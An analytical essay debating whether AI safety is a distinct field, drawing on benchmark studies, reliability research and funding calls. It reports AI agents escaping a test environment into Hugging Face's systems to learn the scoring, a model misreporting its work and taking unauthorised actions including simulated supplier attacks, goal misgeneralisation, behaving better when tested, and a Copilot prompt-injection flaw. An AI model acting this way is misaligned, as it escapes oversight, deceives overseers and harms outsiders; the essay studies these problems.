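In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) asked 30 people who manage the ethical risks of machine learning at six companies for their first reactions to two safety methods, STPA and failure mode and effects analysis. The second method lists the ways each part or step could fail and ranks them by multiplying scores for severity, likelihood and detection. Rismani and colleagues concluded that both methods could give useful structure to companies' existing work, but would be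 difficult to fit into the industry's fast pace. They want researchers to strengthen the methods and test whether they work. Leveson and Khlaaf would object to failure mode and effects analysis, since both say that analysing failures part by part misses the dangers that matter.

There is still little evidence that system safety will work for AI. The interviews recorded what practitioners thought of the methods, so they couldn't show whether using them prevents harm. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) observes that engineers have traditionally used STPA where everyone agrees on what is unsafe, such as a plane crash. People agree much less about what counts as harm from a chatbot. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) lists as an open question whether the accident model behind STPA is as useful for AI as it has been elsewhere.

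These critics partly agree with both sides of the dispute over whether AI safety is a separate field. They agree with Russell that safety has to be designed in from the start, but they don't think AI researchers can do all the design work. They also want specialists who study whole organisations, not only models.

### How safety engineers received Russell's remarks

Russell's remarks in Paris in July 2024 prompted two members of the safety engineers' mailing list to give their opinions of AI companies and of their own profession. Chambers, who wrote "Watch and weep," was struck by Russell's closing words, in which Russell asked how anyone could stop an AI from doing something without knowing how it does it, and answered that he didn't know.

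Ladkin also criticized his own colleagues. He said that ordinary engineering companies, particularly carmakers, had been putting AI into safety-related products for almost two decades, but that some safety engineers with little or no background in computer science were lecturing as experts on AI. He compared them to people who explain how to build compilers without knowing how to parse a formal language. He said many couldn't distinguish the neural networks that NASA had tested in flight control from the language models behind ChatGPT. He also thought that an international technical report on AI and functional safety, published that January, described AI components in a way that didn't match how engineers build them into control systems.

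These are two engineers' opinions and don't represent the profession. Still, if Ladkin is right, AI companies can't simply hand safety over to existing safety engineers. He expected technical standards, probably backed by law, to constrain AI in safety-related systems, as they already do for other digital technology.

### An agent that runs past the coin

Leveson's examples involve parts that follow a written specification. A trained AI system can also go wrong by learning a goal that nobody specified. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco et al., 2021) uses the term "goal misgeneralisation" for when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

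Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. The character starts at the left of each level, and during training the coin is always at the far right. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn from training which one matters.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment, in which researchers trained an agent on the ordinary game and then put the coin in the middle of the level. The agent still got to the end, but typically ignored the coin. The reward was correct throughout, unlike the one for Russell's vacuum cleaner, which was given for the wrong thing.

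An agent's success rate can suggest that it has learnt the right goal when it hasn't. In *CoinRun* (2023), researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels and then moved the coin. The agent still collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.50%. The researchers thought the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava might explain the small difference, and they saw that agent run straight past coins.

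More varied training solved the problem in the 2022 experiment. When the researchers placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each level, the agent learnt to find it anywhere. This supports the view that the problem is ordinary engineering. But the researchers already knew they had to vary the coin's position. The developers of a coding agent would have to guess which of the many things that occur together in training will later occur separately.

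Goal misgeneralisation also shows how reliability can make a system worse. Suppose a coding agent has learnt to make tests pass, because in training that always meant the bug was fixed. A company gives it 1,000 jobs, 100 of which have faulty tests that code can pass with the bug still there. If the agent makes the tests pass 60% of the time, it produces 60 bad repairs that look finished, while the other 40 fail the tests and somebody investigates. If it succeeds 99% of the time, it produces 99 bad repairs that look finished, and only one failure prompts somebody to investigate.

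The better agent also completes 891 of the other 900 jobs, while the weaker one completes 540. With the better agent, the company gets 351 more good repairs but also 39 more hidden bad ones. Even before counting the lost warnings, it is worse off if a hidden bad repair costs more than nine times what a good one earns. Di Langosco and colleagues argue more generally that an agent with the wrong goal might be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its skills to cause arbitrarily bad outcomes.

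### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in what was supposed to be isolation when the agents broke into the real systems of the AI company Hugging Face. METR, which investigated the attack, thought the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored.

Whether this was a failure of reliability depends on the requirement. The agents worked skilfully and persistently towards a better score, so by that measure they were reliable. But OpenAI hadn't meant them to leave the test, and if staying inside was a requirement, they failed it. People who count it as a requirement can treat the incident as an ordinary engineering problem. Developers would train agents to respect limits every time and measure how often they do, which wouldn't require a separate field.

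The attack could also have been a failure of specification. If the agents' objective rewarded a good score and left out the harm to outsiders, the attack is an example of what Russell calls the standard model, and he would want to change how researchers build AI. But the agents might have been trained on a sound objective and learnt to chase scores because good work usually earned high scores in training. That would be goal misgeneralisation, and a better objective alone might not fix it. Both failures can produce the same behaviour, so telling them apart requires somebody to study what agents have learnt to pursue. That is a good argument for having researchers who specialise in this question.

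The incident was a failure of containment, so it is mainly a problem for security engineers. They could strengthen the barriers around a test without changing the model, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But Khlaaf defines security as protecting a system from its environment, and safety as protecting the environment from the system. By her definitions, OpenAI needed security techniques to achieve safety.

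Leveson's work is a reason not to choose only one of these answers. In 1972 a cargo door opened on a DC-10 airliner flying over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and severed control cables, but the pilot managed to land. Investigators recommended changes to the design. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and its only response was to try to stop handlers from forcing doors shut. Less than two years later, the same failure occurred on a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

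OpenAI would need to repair its barriers and retrain its agents, because the current agents might keep looking for other ways out and any gap left in the barriers would remain for the next model. Doing both takes model developers, security engineers and managers willing to delay a test, so it is hard to assign the problem either to AI research or to a separate safety field.

### When a system does what its owner wants

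Even if researchers solved all of these problems and built agents that always did what their owners intended, those agents could still be unsafe. Russell told safety researchers in 2024 that most of them thought human control was essential, but the human controlling an obedient agent could be a thief.

An outsider can also exploit an obedient system. Qi and colleagues describe a flaw, since repaired, in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send a specially written email that might lead the assistant to expose sensitive data, without the user doing anything. Such attacks work because the assistant can't clearly separate the text it should read from the instructions it should follow.

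Owners with lawful aims can also cause harm. Raji and Dobbe discuss a contest that Netflix held to make its film recommendations more accurate. The contest led to a lawsuit over the exposure of customers' private records, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that the company would have been as willing to compromise if customers had had no legal right to sue. They also point to people a model may harm before anyone uses it, such as badly paid workers who label disturbing images for its training.

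Russell would probably reply that he never meant only the owner's intentions. The first principle in *Human Compatible* is that a machine's objective is to realise human preferences, and the people a system harms have preferences too. On this reading, a facial recognition system that helps a government persecute people isn't good AI, however accurate it is.

This answer brings most of the safety engineers' concerns back into Russell's definition, but it doesn't explain how to build such a machine. The basic assistance game has one human, and Russell lists the existence of many people among the complications his theory still has to handle. When people's preferences conflict, somebody has to decide how much weight to give each person's. To deal with deliberate misuse, Russell relies on regulation and on chips that won't run unproven programs, both of which are outside the AI system. A customer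 whose records might leak through a coding agent isn't part of the game unless somebody thinks to include her. Noticing such people is a large part of what Leveson means by writing safety requirements.

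## Whether more capable systems become more robust and reliable

Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety would leave work for specialists even if AI systems became reliable without any special effort. Much of the argument over a separate field depends on whether that happens, which is an empirical question. People who work separately on robustness and reliability add little if both improve whenever a company trains a more capable model, but the case for tracking them separately from capability is much stronger if they lag behind or get worse.

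In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, a review of research up to January 2023, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) treat capability and robustness as separate problems. They link capability to average or best performance and robustness to worst performance, and say researchers already have incentives to improve the best case. A coding agent can improve its average without improving its worst case, for example by fixing 80 bugs in 100 instead of 60 while still wiping a database when it attempts one of the others. Average and worst-case performance could also improve together, so researchers have to measure both.

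### One capability score from twelve benchmarks

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked whether benchmarks used to test safety mostly measure capability. It quantifies a worry that co-authors Hendrycks and Mazeika had raised two years earlier.

The team first built a single capability score. They took models' results on 12 common benchmarks, including MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and GSM8K, which tests school mathematics. They rescaled each benchmark's scores across models to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores that varies most across models. That sum is a model's capability score.

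If there were only two benchmarks, and scores on them tended to rise together, the method would give each a weight of 1/√2, or about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both would get a general capability score of 1.41. A model one standard deviation above average on the first and one below on the second would score 0, because the two results cancel out.

Ren and colleagues did this separately for 27 base models, which have only learnt to predict text, and 26 chat models, which have been further trained to follow instructions. The single score explained 78.3% of the variation among the base models and 70.8% among the chat models. Models that do well on one capability benchmark therefore tend to do well on the others, though the score leaves more than a fifth of the variation in each group unexplained.

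They then ran the same models on each safety benchmark, reversed the scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and computed Spearman's correlation with the capability score, which compares how the two scores rank the models. 100% means the more capable model is always the safer one, 0% means the rankings have no tendency to agree, and −100% means one ranking is the reverse of the other.

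For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. Their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another among chat models. They count correlations below 40% as low.

| Area | Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability (chat models) |
|---|---|---|---|
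| Alignment | MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as judged by a language model | 78.7% |
| Alignment | Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 62.1% |
| Ethics | ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| Ethics | MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Ethics | Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| Bias | Three benchmarks | Avoiding stereotypes and unequal treatment | −37.3% to 33.2% |
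| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| Calibration | RMS calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20.1% |
| Calibration | Brier score | Giving high probability to correct answers | 95.5% |
| Weapons | WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for attacks | −87.5% to −81.1% |

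(The two calibration figures are correlations with accuracy on MMLU, not with the combined score.)

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. Ranking 21 of the chat models by the computing power used to train them gave much the same figures for the strongly correlated benchmarks. This correlation makes safetywashing easy, since a company could raise its "truthfulness" score just by training a larger model.

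Some results went the other way. Among both chat and base models, the more capable ones were more sycophantic. The large negative figures for weapons are less informative because WMDP tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that an attacker might use. A model scores as safer the less it knows, so a more knowledgeable model will almost inevitably do worse.

Calibration results can depend heavily on the choice of formula. Suppose one model is right half the time and always states 50% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, is 0.25 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Lower is better, so the second model scores better only because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues call the Brier score highly misleading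 for comparing different models. They say it may isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on a single model, but they recommend RMS calibration error for both purposes.

### Old attacks and new jailbreaks

Scores on some tests of adversarial robustness closely tracked capability, but on others the more capable models did no better or slightly worse than less capable ones.

| Test | How the attack works | Correlation with capability |
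|---|---|---|
| ANLI | People wrote questions that fooled the models of the time | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Typos, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger changes of wording | 45.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts that people wrote to get round refusals | −31.4% |
| TAP | A language model writes and refines the prompts | −42.8% |
| GCG | A search finds a string of text to add to the request | −28.4% |
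| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that are hard to classify | 97.9% |
| PGD | Small calculated changes to an image's pixels | −41.8% |

The first three tests are older in style. AdvGLUE alters questions in ways tuned to fool BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models, but later models read well enough that most of the changes don't fool them. The original questions had a correlation of 61.7%, close to the figure for the altered ones, so the altered test still mostly measures reading ability.

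Jailbreaks are different because the model usually understands the request. The tests cover 410 kinds of behaviour that break laws or norms, and the model fails if it complies with a request for one. Better reading comprehension doesn't give a model a reason to refuse, and it may even help the model follow a complicated prompt that a weaker one would have misunderstood.

Ren and colleagues describe the older tests as static and the jailbreaks as dynamic, but "dynamic" somewhat overstates the difference, because their jailbreak prompts also came from ready-made collections of attacks transferred from other models. A harder test would use new attacks prepared for each model. The more important difference may be that the older tests measure whether a model fails to understand a question, while the jailbreaks measure whether it agrees to answer one.

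The negative correlations are also uncertain. With 26 models, a rank correlation must be above about 39% or below about -39% to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and two of the three jailbreak results fall short of that. Several of the models also come from the same developers, so there are fewer than 26 independent cases. The results are decent evidence that capability alone didn't protect these models, but weak evidence that it made them easier to attack.

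A model can also seem robust because it is incompetent. Suppose a weak model refuses half of all harmful requests and botches half of the rest, so 75% of attacks fail. A stronger model refuses 60% and answers the others competently, so only 60% fail. The stronger model refuses more often but scores lower on robustness. Testing whether capability improves refusal therefore requires counting refusals and botched answers separately.

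The result for images has a different limitation, which is that all 63 vision models in that comparison had been trained to resist attacks. The models that did better on ordinary photographs tended to be slightly worse at resisting altered pixels. This suggests that the two goals can conflict when developers work on both, but it doesn't show what happens in models without that training.

### What a high correlation shows

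A high correlation with general capability is good evidence that developers can raise a safety score without separate safety work. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should leave such problems to the rest of the field and concentrate on those that will persist as models grow. For about half of the benchmarks, then, people who favour a separate field agree in practice with people who expect ordinary progress to solve the problem.

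A rank correlation doesn't measure how much the scores rise. If three models of increasing capability resist 10%, 11% and 12% of attacks, the rank correlation is 100%, yet the best model still fails against 88% of attacks. Deciding whether ordinary progress is enough also requires knowing how quickly robustness improves with capability and what level users require.

Capability may not be the cause either. A rich company can afford both a larger model and more safety training, which would make the two scores rise together even if neither affected the other. Ren and colleagues' results for base models partly address this concern, because those models haven't had the later training that developers use to shape a chatbot's behaviour. Among base models, TruthfulQA scores still had a 69.7% correlation with capability.

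The most serious objection is that the benchmarks don't measure whether a system is aligned or can be supervised. GPQA is a difficult science exam. Its designers hoped researchers would use it in experiments on how people can supervise a model that knows more than they do, but a capable model's high score doesn't show whether a method of supervision works. Chatbot Arena records which answers people like, and a system could please its users while pursuing something they never intended. Ren and colleagues accept that the benchmarks miss such cases. That is a criticism of the benchmarks, and the table doesn't show that alignment itself improves with capability.

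A low correlation doesn't show that a test is good, since a test that produced random numbers would have one. The study also left out several areas that lacked established benchmarks, including anomaly detection and hidden "trojan" behaviour that an attacker plants during training.

All the language models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a full replication with newer ones. The correlations reflect how developers trained those models, so they may not hold for later ones. If every company adopted a defence that worked better in larger models, resistance to jailbreaks could start to rise with capability. Ren and colleagues allow for this, and say researchers should then work on something else.

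### Fifteen agents tested over and over

A newer Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Its overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, but leaves out safety.

The agents worked on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative and has to follow company policy while it changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used only the remaining 26.

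Each agent did every task five times, then repeated the tasks with five rewordings of the instructions, altered interfaces, and tools that failed 20% of the time. After each task, it rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model checked the records for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that τ-bench is easier to do consistently because an agent has only a limited set of actions to choose from, whereas an agent that slightly misreads a GAIA question may spend the rest of the task searching for the wrong thing.

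The separate measures moved in different ways:

- Agents often succeeded on one run and failed on the next. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.
- Most models coped well with broken tools and changed formats, so there was little room left for improvement. Rewordings caused large drops for several models on GAIA.
- Newer models judged their overall success rate much better, but on GAIA they didn't get better at telling which particular answers were wrong.
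- The newest models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare.

Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Of their results, this is probably the hardest to reconcile with the expectation that reliability improves with scale. They suggest that a model with more ways to solve a problem also has more ways to vary in its behavior.

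The measures were designed to be independent of capability, so citing them as proof that reliability is a separate thing would be circular. Only the trend is evidence, and it depends partly on the formulas.

The consistency formula can give an agent a lower score as it improves. If an agent has the same success rate on every task, its consistency score is (2 × 0.1 − 1)² = 0.64 when that rate is 10%, 0 when it is 50%, and 0.64 again when it is 90%. The chance of succeeding on all five runs, which is closer to what a customer cares about, rises from 0.001% to 3% to 59%. Some of the slow progress may simply reflect tasks that agents used to fail almost every time and now sometimes complete. Further gains in capability would then make the agents more consistent.

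The predictability measure has the opposite bias. It is based on the Brier score, which Ren and colleagues found to follow accuracy almost perfectly across models. A third of the overall reliability score should therefore tend to rise as agents become more accurate. The overall score rose only a little even so, which makes the lag in reliability look more real.

The study has other limits. It used one software framework for each set of tasks, and a better framework might make the same model more reliable. Wherever possible, the researchers also set the models to choose their most likely output, which removes a major source of variation, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use than they were in the study. The researchers have since corrected a mistake in how they calculated consistency in an earlier version.

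### Eight successes in a row

Reliability can lag behind capability simply because succeeding repeatedly is much harder than succeeding once. Suppose a coding agent has a 90% chance of completing a nightly job, and each night's result is independent of the others. The chance that it succeeds eight nights in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

| Chance of success on one run | Chance of eight successes in a row |
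|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% |

Raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 80% looks impressive on a leaderboard, but the agent still fails one task in five, which is too often to trust it for a week. An increase from 90% to 99% looks small, yet if attempts are independent, it more than doubles the chance of eight successes in a row, from about 43% to 92%. For a 90% chance of eight in a row, the agent needs to succeed about 98.7% of the time, so developers starting at 90% have to cut the failure rate from 10% to 1.3%.

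The calculation changes if failures aren't independent. Suppose an agent always succeeds at nine jobs out of ten and always fails at the tenth. If the company picks one job at random and has the agent do it eight times, the chance that all eight attempts succeed is 90%, not 43%. If it gives the agent eight different jobs, each picked at random, the chance is 43% again. Consistency therefore helps much more with a repeated task than with a long project made of many different steps.

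METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, publishes figures that show a similar lag. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve passes 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter.

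METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier, had a horizon of about an hour at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon had grown nearly fivefold, while the 80% horizon, which demands more reliability, had grown less than twofold.

If an agent had the same small chance of failing in each minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. Its actual 80% horizon was 27 minutes, which suggests that it also failed at fairly short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length. METR instead attributed the wide gap between the two horizons to Opus 4.5 doing unusually well on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length.

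These numbers are rough. METR gave a range of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for the 50% estimate, and in March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. It put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't give reliable measurements above that length. Because this is only a lower bound, nobody can say whether the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has closed. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the 80% horizon was doubling about every four months.

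The horizons also don't show how consistently a model performs on repeated runs of one task. An 80% horizon of 27 minutes may mean that the model sometimes fails each task of that length, or that it always fails a fifth of them. Rabanser and colleagues wanted to distinguish these two kinds of agent.

### Superhuman Go programs

The best Go programs have played better than any human for years. In 2022, however, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues built a program that beat KataGo, one of the strongest, in more than 97% of games when KataGo was playing at superhuman strength.

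Human amateurs could easily beat their program, but it had found a blind spot in KataGo by training against a fixed copy of it. The program would let KataGo build a large group of stones in a ring, then surround the ring. KataGo wouldn't defend the group until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player, learnt the strategy and won 14 out of 15 games without a computer's help. Giving KataGo more time per move made the attack less successful but didn't stop it.

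KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from the attack. In 2024 a group that included Pelrine and Gleave tested three defences: this training, repeated rounds in which attackers and defenders trained against each other, and a different type of neural network. The defences helped against attacks that their designers had already seen, but newly trained attackers won 91% of games against the first, 81% against the second and 78% against the third.

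This is strong evidence against the idea that sufficiently capable systems automatically become robust. It also counts against the idea that LeCun's trial and error would work quickly, since repairing the known flaw left others for the next attacker to find. But attackers may have an unusual advantage in Go, because they could practise against an unchanging copy of the program while they searched for its weaknesses. KataGo is about as reliable as a Go program could be against ordinary opponents, which is enough for a customer who only wants a strong practice partner.

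A language model's owner can watch for suspicious users and block them, which a Go program can't do in the middle of a game. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably point to such outside controls. The experiment is better evidence about the model on its own than about the whole product.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release, is an example of a commercial model that became more capable but behaved worse in some ways. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that it was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it would push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.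 OpenAI calls the second problem "scope authorization".

Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. An agent that tries another route after an error message will finish more work, but the same habit can lead it to bypass a deliberate barrier. If Jain is right, training for persistence can improve an agent's capability scores while making it less likely to stay within limits.

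Models haven't behaved steadily worse as they have become more capable. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra early that month, it said the model was better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and credited improvements throughout training. Here a more capable model seems to have behaved better too, though after deliberate work on its behaviour.

Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports different results from simulated security exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute. GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra reasoned that an action was out of bounds and then took it anyway.

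The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and it said the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have affected the results. The comparison also has the same flaw as the jailbreak scores. Completing such an attack takes skill, so the older models may have scored lower partly because they couldn't do it. Counting attempts as well as completed attacks would help separate restraint from lack of skill.

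OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable model for complex professional projects. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's assessment that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI also found that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and changed when it refuses risky requests.

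Similar scores could mean that alignment had kept pace with capability. The blogger argues instead that the challenge grows as models improve, so a developer that only maintains its scores is losing ground. Part of his reason is that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when observed, its scores would look better than the way it usually behaves, and capability would then make reliability harder to measure as well as harder to achieve. OpenAI conceded in a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

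OpenAI hasn't published enough about GPT-6.1 Astra for outsiders to judge how large the decline was, and one model can't establish a trend. Still, the episode shows that a leading company's new model can be more capable than its predecessor but less dependable in ways that matter to users. It also gives some support to Russell's side, because OpenAI treated the behaviour as a defect serious enough to stop the product, as an engineer would treat a swaying bridge.

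### What would settle the question

The main obstacle to answering this question is that a new commercial model usually has both more capability and more training aimed at improving its behavior. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that companies deliberately trained for better calibration and fewer broken rules, but can't confirm it because the companies keep their methods secret. An improvement in reliability could therefore come from scale alone or from the separate effort whose value is in dispute.

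An experiment could separate the effect of model size from the effect of work on robustness and reliability. Researchers would train a series of increasingly large models by the same ordinary method, and a matching series with that work added. They would give both series the same tasks many times, record the share of tasks each model completes on every run, and train new attackers against each model with an equal budget. They would also test whether each model is capable of the forbidden behavior, so that a model isn't counted as robust merely because it lacks the ability.

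Suppose the smallest ordinary model fails 10% of the time, the largest fails 1%, and the largest with added work fails 0.9%. The added work would have made almost no difference, and the people who expect robustness to come with capability would be right. If the largest ordinary model still failed 8% of the time and the largest with added work failed 1%, they would be wrong, at least about that kind of failure. The researchers would have to report accidents and attacks separately, because the result might well differ between them, as it did between the old tests and the jailbreaks.

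Whether the gap between the two series shrinks as the models grow matters as much as its size. If it shrinks, a separate effort is useful now but will be needed only for a limited time. If it stays the same or widens, the effort will be needed for as long as people keep building larger models by the same methods.

Academic groups could run a small version of this experiment on open models. The result would be suggestive, but a trend among small models may not hold for large ones, and only a few companies can afford to train large models twice. Those companies could get part of the answer more cheaply by publishing how each new model performs before and after safety training, using the same tests each time.

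## What the name does to funding and hiring

A funder asked to pay for an experiment on model size and robustness would have to decide whether it counts as safety research. Funders write their answers to that question into the eligibility rules for each call for proposals. If robustness counted as plain AI research, the people who study it would compete for general research money and general engineering jobs. The rules of past calls and the history of company safety teams are documented, but what would have happened without the label is mostly conjecture, since nobody has distributed the same budget with and without it.

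### What the calls include and exclude

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), one of the earliest calls for proposals, didn't use the phrase "AI safety". It set out the rules for spending about $6 million of the $10 million that Elon Musk gave in January 2015 for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute accepted only projects that would make AI "more robust and/or beneficial", and it ruled out "the standard goal of making AI more capable".

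But the institute also wanted to pay for work that would otherwise go undone. It expected good candidates for its grants to be poor candidates for government research agencies or corporate laboratories, and vice versa. The two rules can conflict. For example, a project to make a car's cameras work in fog is about robustness, but a carmaker would probably pay for it.

Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, announced that 37 teams, chosen from almost 300 proposals, would share about $7 million, an average of $190,000 each. Part of the money came from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, which explains the contribution, describes the competition as an important step for the "nascent field of AI safety research". The same grants were therefore described under two names, and the rule against capability work didn't depend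 on either.

The almost 300 proposals are good evidence that researchers wanted the money, but weaker evidence that the competition created new research, because some applicants may have redescribed work they already planned. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy considered the harder question of which projects it had actually been responsible for funding.

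In 2023 an ordinary government funder, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), entered the field. Its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme, run with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, offered researchers $20 million over two years. NSF counted robustness and reliability as kinds of safety, along with resistance to rare disasters and reliability when people make mistakes. But it excluded projects that would make systems safer mainly as a "downstream effect" of better performance on standard measures such as accuracy.

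That is close to the test Hendrycks and Mazeika had proposed a year earlier, though NSF didn't ask applicants to measure capability. It asked them to state their notion of safety in plain English, list the conditions under which it would hold, and show how they would check it. Applicants for the larger grants, worth up to $1.5 million, also had to run experiments on a real system, or NSF would return the proposal without review.

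NSF left out research on defending systems against adversaries. A team that wanted to stop a coding agent from obeying instructions hidden in a public code library would have had to apply elsewhere, although many people would consider that a safety problem.

Federal News Network presented the NSF programme as an attempt to apply lessons from bridges and aircraft to software. Russell uses the same comparison to argue that safety should be part of AI, though NSF pursued that goal with a separate budget. The first awards totalled $10.9 million, according to NSF, and ExecutiveGov counted 11 projects. NSF has since archived the call for proposals, which had its last deadline in January 2024.

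Open Philanthropy used the name in the title of its 2025 funding call, *A Call for AI Safety Research*. It planned to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 research areas, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It invited people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply. It also offered start-up money for new university labs, including to researchers still looking for a faculty job, so a call like this can create jobs as well as fund projects.

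In its detailed criteria for work on misbehaving models, Open Philanthropy (2025) asked for "competent" violations, in which a model skilfully pursues something its developers tried to forbid. It excluded cases where the model hallucinates, misunderstands or makes a mistake, because it expected developers to fix those as they made models more capable. The criteria would therefore cover a coding agent that deletes logs to hide what it did, but not one that deletes a database because it misread the file name.

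Open Philanthropy had in effect treated work on honest mistakes as ordinary AI research and kept the safety label for the problems it thought would remain. Ren and colleagues gave safety researchers much the same advice. But Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability lagged behind accuracy in their tests, so some honest mistakes may last longer than the funder assumed. Still, customers have a reason to pay for fixing frequent mistakes, so it is sensible for a philanthropist not to fund that work.

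Open Philanthropy's criteria contain no general ban on capability gains. In one area, work on models that do more of their reasoning in readable text, applicants had to go beyond what companies already had an incentive to do. In other areas, Open Philanthropy asked about capability mainly to find out how much a safety method would reduce it. For example, for new kinds of model that are easier to understand, it wanted an analysis of how much harder it would be to match the best existing systems using them.

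The British government used the word "alignment" when it launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 as a £15 million fund. By the following February the total had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The UK AI Security Institute, which runs the project, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grants, about one for every 13 applications.

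The UK government's grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, defines alignment broadly enough to include AI that "performs reliably in high-stakes environments" under human oversight. On its own, that definition would cover a great deal of ordinary engineering. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets a narrower scope. A project must help prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security", or help design systems that don't attempt such actions.

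According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, assessors first judged whether a proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it. None of these criteria concerns capability gains. The project also offered private investment to help researchers turn alignment methods into products, and the UK government promoted it partly as removing a barrier to AI adoption. The criteria offer no safeguard to someone who fears that better alignment will speed up deployment.

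Schmidt Sciences' 2026 funding call uses yet another name, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*. It covers robustness when conditions change, but excludes "near-term product engineering" and general capability tests with no clear link to safety. It also excludes hunting for jailbreaks unless the work contributes to the basic science of robustness. Schmidt Sciences offered up to $1 million per project in one tier and $1 million to $5 million in another, with a deadline in May.

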